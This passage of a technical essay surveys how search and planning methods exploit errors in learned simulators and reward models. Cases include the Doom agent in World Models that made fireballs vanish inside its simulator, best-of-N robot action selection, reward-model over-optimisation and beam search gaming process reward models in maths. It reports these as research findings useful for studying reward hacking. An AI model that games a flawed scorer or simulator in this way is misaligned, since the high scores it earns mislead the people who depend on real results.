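A lone planner also loses the guarantee that random play never overrates a plan. Random play still can't collect more reward on average than the best play inside the simulator, but that play may collect rewards that don't exist outside it.

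### An agent that stopped the fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room in a level of the video game Doom. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

They first recorded 10,000 games by an agent that moved at random. One neural network learnt from these recordings to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learnt to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Together the networks formed a simulator that could stand in for the game. An evolutionary algorithm then tried many versions of a small controller, let each play simulated games, and favoured those that survived longest.

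This method evaluates each controller by playing simulated games to the end, without a value network, much as a planner with full rollouts evaluates a plan. It does not use tree search.

In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from throwing any fireballs in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. *World Models* describes this as cheating, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that extinguishing fireballs isn't part of the real game. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which made errors in the simulation easier to find.

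Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. They controlled the amount of randomness with a temperature setting, trained a controller at each of five temperatures, and tested each controller in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
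| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures had learnt nothing useful. At 0.10, the main reason was that the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, rather than exploitation. Almost any controller would have got a near-perfect score because the simulator was wrong everywhere, so the algorithm didn't need to search for its errors.

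As the temperature rose to 1.15, the simulated score fell and the real score increased. A trick that depends on an exact series of predictions stops working when the predictions vary. At 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the agent learnt less. Someone who saw only the simulated scores would have chosen the controller from 0.10, so finding the best temperature required testing in real games.

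### MuZero's learned model

MuZero's simulator predicts hidden states, which are lists of numbers, rather than images. A representation network turns the current observation into a hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a value for that state and a probability for each action.

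To train the three networks, the program takes a stretch of real play and runs its actions through the model, typically for five or ten steps. It then adjusts the networks so that predicted rewards match the real ones, predicted moves match those its tree search preferred, and predicted values match a combination of real rewards and search results. The hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions, such as background colour.

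*What model does MuZero learn?* compares MuZero's learned model with the true simulator in three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted total reward accurately over short sequences of actions, but the error grew with each added step, even for actions that MuZero itself would choose.

The researchers then examined every possible sequence of four or eight actions from a sample of positions. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors in evaluating the better policies that the same agents learnt later. A search inside such a model may therefore miss an improvement because the model's estimate of its value is too low.

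To measure how much the learned model contributed to planning, the researchers replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts inside the model. For comparison, they ran the same search in the true simulator. In some runs, they also replaced the policy network's move probabilities with equal ones so that the search could explore more freely.

| Task | Free search in the learned model | Search guided by the policy network |
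|---|---|---|
| Pole | Worked to some degree, but much worse than in the true simulator | Better than the policy network alone |
| Spacecraft | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

Even where the guided search improved on the policy network, it gained much less than in the true simulator. The rollouts followed the same rules in both simulators, so the differences must come from the learned model. Replacing a value network with random rollouts gives little protection if the rollouts run in a model that is inaccurate for unfamiliar actions.

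MuZero's policy network saves time, as AlphaZero's does, but it also helps by keeping the search near familiar actions and away from places where the simulator is unreliable. In the pole task, the simulated paths had smaller errors when the policy network guided the search. This protection should weaken as the search grows, since the policy network's influence fades.

The experiment shows that free search in the learned model fails. Because it measured the size of the model's errors but not their direction, it doesn't show how often the search fails by picking plans that the model overrates.

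### Planning from recorded data

MuZero normally acts in the real environment as it learns, so a plan that fails there becomes training data. MuZero Unplugged, a later version, can learn entirely from recorded games. If its search then finds an action that the model overrates, the program can't try the action and correct the error.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, tested how this affects the search. On a set of small tasks, MuZero Unplugged performed poorly when it had only 1% of the recorded data, and also when it ran many simulations and searched deeply. Limiting the depth while keeping the number of simulations high recovered much of the lost performance, which is good evidence that the errors came from long simulated paths.

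They then replaced the tree search with a method that simulates each action for one step, uses a learned value of the resulting position, and keeps the policy close to the better actions in the recordings. On 12 Atari games, this method scored 194% and MuZero Unplugged scored 151%, where 100% means playing as well as the agent that made the recordings. In a simple game of catching a falling object, they made recordings in which random moves replaced half of the agent's actions. With these recordings, MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40 out of 1, and the one-step method scored 0.92.

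These comparisons changed more than search depth, since MuZero Unplugged also had no rule keeping it close to the recordings. The experiment that varied only the depth limit better isolates the effect of depth.

A one-step method depends heavily on its learned value, so the best planning depth depends on whether the value or the simulator is less accurate. Suppose the learned value is wrong by up to 0.4, and each step of lookahead reduces the effect of this error by 10%. Suppose also that the simulator adds an error of up to 0.01 at the first step, 0.02 at the second, and so on.

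| Steps simulated | Largest error from the simulator | Largest error from the value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 0.05 | 2.15 |

With this learned simulator, a planner that simulates three steps and then uses the learned value has a smaller possible error than one that simulates 20. If the simulator were exact, the column for simulator errors would be all zeros, and longer rollouts would always reduce the total.

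### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

A planner could avoid some of these errors if it could identify unreliable predictions. Ordinary tree search records only an average result for each move, which doesn't show whether the value is based on thousands of training examples or is a guess about something new. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds to each node an estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data would reduce.

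The program estimates uncertainty from how unfamiliar a situation is, for example by counting how often similar ones appeared in training. During backup, it carries the variance of each result up the tree along with the result itself. If $u_k$ is the variance of the total reward from step $k$ onwards and $r_k$ is the variance of the predicted reward at that step, then

$$u_k = r_k + \gamma^2 u_{k+1}$$

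where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The value at the leaf supplies the last term. For example, if three predicted rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the leaf value has one of 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 1, the variance is $3\times 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.19$. The standard deviation of the result is therefore about 0.44.

Epistemic MCTS averages the standard deviations of its simulations because they all use the same model and may all share the same error. If each simulation has an uncertainty of 0.44, the uncertainty of their average stays at 0.44 however many simulations it runs. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 simulations would reduce the uncertainty to 0.044.

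When choosing which move to simulate, the program replaces the average result $Q$ with

$$Q + \beta\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose a familiar move has a value of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and an unfamiliar move has a value of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.4. With $\beta = 1$ they score 0.65 and 1.30, so the program explores the unfamiliar one. A negative $\beta$ makes the search pessimistic: with $\beta = -1$ the familiar move wins by 0.55 to 0.50.

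Oren and colleagues tested only the exploring version. In one task, the agent had to write code in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and got a reward only if the code passed every test. On the harder of two problems, Epistemic MCTS found a correct program after far fewer attempts than AlphaZero. It also solved Deep Sea, a grid in which only one path leads to the reward and small penalties discourage the agent from following it. AlphaZero could hardly solve Deep Sea. A version of MuZero that estimated uncertainty without carrying it through the search tree solved a 40-row grid in two of five runs and never solved a 50-row grid.

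The exploring version deliberately seeks out places where the model may be wrong, so its better exploration isn't evidence that it resists exploitation. Seeking out those places is useful in training because the real result then corrects the model, but the same setting would be dangerous for a plan that has to work the first time. Oren and colleagues propose a negative $\beta$ to reduce overestimates, but they didn't test it. It would work only if the program were highly uncertain where its errors were large, which wasn't true of the delivery firm's confident error about the closed bridge.

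### Choosing among a robot's proposed actions

In the MuZero experiments, the learned model had many errors at once. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues instead added known errors by hand to an accurate simulator, so they could score each chosen action in both the flawed and the accurate version.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In this study, such a model proposed $N$ short movements at a time. The simulator predicted the next five control steps for each, a rule scored each movement on a combination of safety and task progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The whole experiment took place in simulation, but the errors affected only which movement was chosen.

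The researchers tried three kinds of error. One added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. A "perfect verifier" used the accurate simulator. An episode counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Verifier, all 60 test cases | Safe completion, $N=1$ | Safe completion, $N=75$ | Episodes with a violation, $N=75$ |
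|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 43.8% | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Flawed, average of three | 43.8% | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Without selection, 10.3% of episodes had a violation. Selection with a flawed simulator was better overall than no selection, but it lost about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible gain in safety.

In some groups of tasks, more search worsened results. In the hardest tasks with simulated human hands, where the arm responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as $N$ rose from 30 to 75. When the researchers ran more episodes, safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, while safe completion with the perfect verifier stayed above 80%.

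Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results because it showed the effect, so it probably exaggerates the typical decline. The first fall is only six episodes, from 41 out of 50 to 35. The predicted reward also fell over the same range, so this isn't over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation is clearer in a task of placing a frying pan. With noisy positions, the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as $N$ went from 5 to 75, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although its success rate reached 100% with the perfect verifier.

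The researchers also counted chosen movements that looked safe in the flawed simulator but broke a rule in the accurate one. In 400 episodes with the over-responsive arm, this count rose from 16 to 42 as $N$ increased. With noisy positions, they reused saved decisions, discarded every movement that looked unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. The count rose from 95 at $N=5$ to 161 at $N=75$. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the researchers left out decisions in which no movement looked safe, and there were 268 of these at $N=5$ but none at $N=75$. The results for the over-responsive arm don't have this problem, and they show that a safety check is weaker than it seems if it uses the same simulator as the rest of the search, because a larger search finds more of the dangerous movements that pass the check.

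Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped somewhat. With the over-responsive arm and 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. This is slightly above the perfect verifier's 49.8%, though the difference could be due to chance. The perfect verifier also looks only five control steps ahead, and its score may not reflect how the whole task will turn out.

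Other robot research has found larger losses when the reward model itself is learned. Khattar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Bakshi and Bose in which planning with rewards learned from human preferences cut the true return by up to 76%.

### A learned scorer for driving plans

Learned components can also correct weaknesses in a planner. In TreeIRL, the tree search simulates eight seconds of driving in half-second steps, and at each step it has five options for how sharply to change the car's acceleration. A simple formula calculates the car's motion, and a trained network predicts the motion of other vehicles. These predictions don't depend on what the car does. After 400 simulations, the search passes 100 candidate plans to the learned scorer.

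Tomov and colleagues tried several ways to finish the rollouts. A trained driving policy led to fewer collisions but slower progress, and using it throughout the search took about 900 milliseconds per decision, while the car needed a decision within 100 milliseconds. A standard formula for following the vehicle ahead took about 10 milliseconds and worked better than driving on at a constant speed, so they chose the formula.

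They then tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver who took over whenever the car's driving seemed unsafe. DriveIRL, an earlier system, uses the same type of scorer but takes its candidates from a fixed set of manoeuvres.

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with a safety filter | 87.9 | 6.8 |
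| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 |

Adding the scorer to the tree search more than doubled the distance between takeovers. The same type of scorer did much worse with DriveIRL's menu. One likely reason is that the tree search had already concentrated on sensible plans, leaving the scorer few dangerous ones to overrate. The scorer also doesn't influence which plans the tree search explores, so its errors can't steer the search. The road tests compared sets of one and 100 candidates, and a much larger set might still contain plans that the scorer wrongly prefers.

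Simulation predicted the size of these differences poorly. In 717 detailed simulations, DriveIRL had front collisions in 5% of runs and TreeIRL in 3%. On the road, TreeIRL went more than 12 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL. Collisions and takeovers aren't equivalent measures, because a safety driver may take over when no collision would have followed, and Tomov and colleagues confirmed that this happened often. But DriveIRL also braked and accelerated more smoothly than TreeIRL in simulation, whereas on the road the test team reported more jerky driving from DriveIRL.

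### A learned value with an accurate simulator

*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) added a learned value to VLAPS, a robot planner that used an exact simulator. VLAPS runs a tree search over movements proposed by a vision-language-action model and normally stops when it finds a simulated success, but it doesn't estimate how promising an unfinished attempt is. V-VLAPS makes this estimate with a small network trained on the results of attempts that the vision-language-action model made without planning.

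| Method | Success with up to 10 minutes of search | Success with up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| VLAPS | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| V-VLAPS | 87.4% | 91.6% |

Without any search, the robot succeeded in 60.2% of episodes, so search in an accurate simulator accounts for most of the improvement. With the shorter limit, the learned value made no difference on average. In three difficult tasks, 13 of the 15 failures with the learned value occurred because the search ran out of time before choosing a first movement. The network gave every option there a value between −0.01 and 0.02, which didn't help the search choose. With more time, the search reached positions closer to success, where the values probably differed more. The gain of 3.2 percentage points is suggestive, but with 500 episodes per method it could be partly luck.

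This design limits the harm from the network's errors. If the network overrates a hopeless branch, the search wastes time there but doesn't find a false success, because the exact simulator determines whether the robot has completed the task. The search can still run out of time and leave the robot with a poor choice of action. A real robot's planner would have to replace the exact simulator with an accurate one, either built or learned, and the robot could still drop the mug when following a plan that succeeded in simulation.

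## Language-model experiments: learned scorers and completed answers

When a language model works through a maths problem, each action adds some text to the solution so far. A planner can therefore compute the next state exactly, without a learned simulator. It still has to value unfinished solutions, and two methods are common. A learned scorer, such as a process reward model or a value network, can rate the text so far. Alternatively, a language model can finish the solution several times, and the planner can count how many final answers are correct.

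These completions are rollouts sampled from a trained model, so their success rate measures how well that model does from this point. Uniformly random rollouts would be impractical, because a program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token ending about once in $10^{47}$ attempts.

If a correct final answer is the real objective, rollout bias can't make a step look better than it is, because there is no opponent. But checking an answer requires the correct answer or a program that can verify it. Developers have answer keys for their training problems, but a user with a new problem usually doesn't, so the system has to use a learned scorer or a majority vote to judge completed answers too.

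### Over-optimising a reward model

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. This model chose between pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

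They optimised by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reinforcement learning. To measure how far each method had moved from the original language model, they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-$n$, that divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

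The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the best-of-$n$ gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. The fall is slow because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

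Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Aouad and colleagues note that the 2022 experiments didn't establish a scaling law for the amount of comparison data. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. In reinforcement learning, penalising the divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

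Independent normal errors alone wouldn't make the gold score fall, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Their experiments can't measure errors that the gold model shares with the proxies, or differences between the gold model's scores and what people want.

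In maths, researchers can compare a reward model with the correct answers instead of a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each question and let a general-purpose reward model pick one. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).

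They also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K questions, and used its prediction error on a new answer as the penalty.

| Questions | Reward model, best $N$ | Reward model, $N=512$ | Reward model with penalty, $N=512$ | Penalty alone, $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
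| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K, but it also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, picking the least unusual answer without using the reward model's score worked better than combining the two measures. A reward model trained on maths might produce smaller declines, so the size of these declines may not be typical.

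### Scoring every step

Best-of-$N$ uses the scorer once, on finished answers, while beam search uses it after every step. In beam search, the language model generates several next steps for each partial solution, the scorer ranks all the results, and the program extends only the best few.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared the two methods on 500 competition problems. They used Google's PaLM 2 and a process reward model trained on the results of completions. An earlier reward model, trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions, had been easy to exploit even with best-of-$N$, probably because PaLM 2's solutions look different from GPT-4's.

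Beam search clearly beat best-of-$N$ with small budgets, but often did worse as budgets approached the maximum of 256 samples. On the two easiest fifths of the problems, its accuracy fell as the budget grew. On the next two fifths it stayed ahead of best-of-$N$, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Some of the solutions it chose ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. These solutions suggest that the search was exploiting the reward model, rather than just failing to find better solutions.

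Snell and colleagues also tested short rollouts. To score a step, the program wrote up to $k$ further steps and used the reward model's score at the point it reached. This multiplies the number of samples needed by $k+1$, so with $k=3$ a budget of 256 samples allows only 64 candidates. At equal budgets, these rollouts generally did worse than the other methods. Because the final score still came from the reward model, the result isn't evidence against rollouts that end in a checked answer.

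*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with writing many separate solutions, measuring coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, beam search using a process reward model was over 20 percentage points ahead with one finished solution per problem, but about 5 points behind with 32. On competition problems, it ended nearly 30 points behind, and beam search with a value network ended about 20 points behind.

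Although beam search fell behind, its coverage still rose as it finished more solutions. But when the researchers kept eight partial solutions at a time and only increased the number of candidate steps, coverage stopped improving and sometimes fell. In 77–89% of the problems that the search with the value network failed to solve, the candidates at some step included at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the scorer discarded every such candidate.

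The comparison equalized the number of finished solutions but not the amount of computation. Beam search wrote about eight candidate steps for each one it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text. With equal computation, separate solutions would have had even higher coverage. However, coverage counts as success only if something can then pick out the correct solution.

Fei Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the value network's score for each partial solution with the score of a single completion. This increased how often the search kept at least one promising candidate by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the problems. Choosing candidates partly at random, with better-scored ones more likely, increased it by 2.0 to 11.8 points and needed no completions. The value network also scored the completed solutions, so this experiment doesn't test the use of checked answers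 either.

### Separating the scorer from the search rule

A survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), attributes declines of this kind to imperfect rewards. The search rule could also cause them, since Nguyen and Ramanujan found that tree search can get worse even with perfect evaluations. Two experiments from 2026 help separate these causes, one by changing only the scorer and the other by changing only the search.

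Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search on 5,975 questions with two scorers, a process reward model and perplexity. Perplexity measures how confident the language model is in its own text. The table compares results at a beam width of 4 to results without selection.

| Language model | Change with perplexity | Change with reward model |
|---|---|---|
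| Qwen 2.5, 7B | about 0 | +3.4 points, to 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points, to 65.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points, to 51.2% |

Whether this search helps or hurts therefore depends on the scorer. At width 4, a run on one of the ten subjects took about a week on a single A100 graphics chip, so the researchers stopped at that width.

They explain the result with the optimiser's curse. If one correct candidate is better than its rivals by $\Delta$, and scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, they estimate that search helps only up to about

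$$1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. That is fewer than 3 when $\Delta=\sigma$ and about 91 when $\Delta=3\sigma$. Beyond that number, the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. But under these assumptions the correct candidate is still likelier to win than any particular wrong one, so selection still beats a random pick. Independent noise can explain why search stops helping much, but not why Llama lost 5.4 points. Perplexity must sometimes favour worse steps, perhaps because they are fluent or repetitive.

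In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) compared an AlphaZero-style tree search with their own version, ReSCALE, at three budgets, using the same scorer for both. They trained Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They also trained the scorer, a value network, on the results of Llama 2's solutions.

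| Task | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

AlphaZero-style search got worse at the largest budget on both tasks, but ReSCALE didn't. ReSCALE still gained little from extra computation. On GSM8K, going from the middle budget to the largest more than doubled its token use and raised its score by half a percentage point, which is less than the variation between settings. Even the smallest tree search scored higher on GSM8K and used fewer tokens than best-of-32 with the same value network, which scored 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens.

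ReSCALE mainly changes how the search divides its simulations among the possible next steps at the root. It first samples several different steps from the language model's distribution by adding random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the steps' log-probabilities and keeping the highest results. Sequential halving then divides each round's simulations equally among the remaining steps and drops the worse half after each round. With 24 simulations and eight steps, each step gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third. AlphaZero's rule could have given most of the 24 to an early favourite.

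Ugadiarov and colleagues found that when AlphaZero-style search got a problem wrong, it had given most of its visits to a few steps, and that larger budgets made this worse. In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Putting AlphaZero's selection rule back at the root lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

The value network was the same throughout, so the decline depended on the search rule. But the network's errors may also have contributed by directing visits to the wrong steps. ReSCALE also relies heavily on the network. After the first round, a lead of 0.1 in estimated value counts as much as being about 160 times more likely under the language model. Halving guarantees the alternatives a few simulations, but it can't retain a good step that the network keeps underrating. Testing AlphaZero's original rule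 with a more accurate scorer would show how much the network contributed. The larger budgets also allowed wider and deeper trees, so the decline may not come from the number of simulations alone.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) identifies another problem with visit counts. Two branches of a language model's search tree may express the same idea in different words, but ordinary tree search counts their visits separately, so it can explore one idea many times. The paper proposes LPC-MCTS, which shares counts between related branches. A trained model estimates these counts, which adds another learned component to the search.

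### Completions instead of a value network

Training allows a cleaner comparison of the two ways to value unfinished solutions, because developers have the answer keys. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, normally uses a value network to estimate which steps of a solution improved its chances of being correct. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced the network with completions and left the rest of PPO unchanged. The current language model writes nine endings from each step of a solution, and the step's value is the share of endings with the right final answer.

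They then tested both kinds of estimate against the average of 256 completions from the same point. The value network looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in results. Yet when they sampled five possible next steps, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. It also rated some hopeless solutions as promising, and vice versa. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more closely. The errors of the nine-completion estimates shrank, because the ending becomes more predictable as more of the solution is written.

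About 70–90% of the estimates from completions were within 0.05 of the 256-sample average, while the share of the network's estimates that were this close started low and rose to 65%. These figures reflect how many steps are nearly certain to succeed or fail. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine completions has a standard deviation of 0.17 and can never be within 0.05 of the true value, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Completions give noisy estimates for uncertain steps, but that noise averages out over training, unlike a network's bias.

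The extra text made each training step slower, but training needed fewer steps. On the same hardware, the time to match PPO's best accuracy on competition problems was as follows:

| Language model | Time per training step, compared with PPO | Steps needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1B | up to 5 times as long | about 11% as many | about 33% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | up to twice as long | about 36% as many | about 66% |

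PPO's value network also needed 112 gigabytes of memory for the larger model. Using nine completions instead of one or three raised accuracy and still shortened the total time.

This is good evidence that checked completions can be worth the extra compute during training, but it applies less directly to search. In training, the language model keeps changing, and the value network has to adjust to it. A planner normally uses a fixed language model, so a value network trained on that model's solutions may be more accurate.

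*ReST-RL* (2025) argues for scoring solutions before they are complete. Its proof compares two estimates that use the same number of simulations. One continues the solution by a single step and applies a value model, and the other completes the solution and applies a reward model. If both models are unbiased and equally noisy, the first estimate tends to vary less, because completing the solution adds the randomness of every later step. The crucial assumption is that the models are unbiased, and the value network in the VinePPO experiments was biased.

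The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that completions give unbiased estimates only for the sampling procedure that produced them. For instance, feeding a partial solution back into a model may not exactly reproduce the model's state when it wrote that solution. Completions also require more computation as the number of positions valued and the number of completions from each increase. A ten-step solution with nine completions per step needs 90 completions, although those from later steps are shorter.

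### An estimate from eight completions

Developers can generate completions once, during training, and teach a process reward model to predict their results. Math-Shepherd (2024) popularised this approach. It labels each step of a solution by how often completions from that step reach the right answer. The trained model can score a new step without generating completions, but its scores are again learned predictions, and a search can exploit their errors.

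Take the question "What is the perimeter of a square with sides of length 4?" A solution begins with the false statement that the perimeter is the side length squared. A language model completes it eight times:

| Completions | What they do | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | calculate $4^2$ | 16 | right |
| 1 | notices the mistake and adds the four sides | 16 | right |
| 1 | miscalculates $4^2$ | 8 | wrong |

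The estimated value is $7/8 = 0.875$, which is the "soft" label. A "hard" label marks a step as correct if any completion succeeds, so here it is 1. Both labels give a high score to a false statement. For a square with sides of length 5, the same rule would give 25 instead of 20. Sampling more completions would make the estimated success rate more precise, but the statement would still be false.

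The 0.875 label is a good prediction of whether the model will answer this question correctly. It becomes an error only when developers use it to judge whether the step is correct. On hard problems, the opposite error can occur, and a correct step can get a low label. If the model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, and the step gets a label of 0.

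Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much such labels matter. They trained process reward models on three kinds of label and tested each in two ways. In the first test, the model chose one of eight answers to each question. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there was none. The score for the second test combines accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without them.

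| Source of the labels | Solutions labelled | Accuracy when choosing from eight answers | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgement by another language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Labels from completions were slightly better than the others for choosing answers, but a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. Labels from people were much better for finding errors, even with less than a third as many solutions. Labels from completions predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, so a reward model trained on them partly learns to recognise solutions that will do so, whether or not each step is sound.

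*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this as a conflict in the method. A step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it, but a completion-based label does. *SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes most of the noise to the limits of the model writing the completions.

Zhang and colleagues tried counting a step as correct only if more than a set number of the eight completions succeeded, but results got worse as they raised that number from one to seven. A higher threshold rejects more wrong steps that pass by luck, but also more correct steps on hard problems. They got better results by keeping only the solutions in which the completions and another language model agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the other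 model's labels.

Labeling steps with completions avoids paying human annotators but takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues began with about 500,000 problems and collected at least six solutions to each. If each solution had ten steps, eight completions per step would come to about 240 million completions. Using more completions per step to reduce the noise would increase the computation proportionally, and they suggest the benefit might not justify it.

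### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The square is an invented example, but language models also reach right answers through false steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies such cases from a small model trained only on final answers. In some, the mistake has no effect, as when a solution finds $x=-5$ instead of $5$ but the question asks for $|x|$. In others, a faulty method happens to give the right number, as with the square. The "miracle steps" of the title are jumps from confused or invalid work to the correct result without a derivation.

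Stronger models make such errors too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. The count includes any false claim, so some of these errors may be minor. Errors are also hard to locate. Human experts and a pair of language models independently labelled many of the same solutions, and when both reported an error, they named the same step only about half the time.

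They also tested whether other language models could find the errors, with and without the correct answer. Giving the models the answer raised their average accuracy from 64% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, and there was no sign of improvement on solutions that had a right answer but a false step. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of these wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. The models were mostly checking whether a solution's answer matched the one they were given.

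Reward models trained on completions have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues selected test solutions that reached the right answer despite wrong steps. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

Flawed reasoning doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number 16, and for that task a planner that values steps by checked completions is pursuing the right objective. If the reasoning also has to be correct, as in a proof or a method that people will reuse, then the check has wrongly accepted each of these solutions. Yeadon and colleagues took only one solution per question from each model, so their results don't show whether a search over many solutions would find more flawed ones that pass.

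### Comparisons at equal cost

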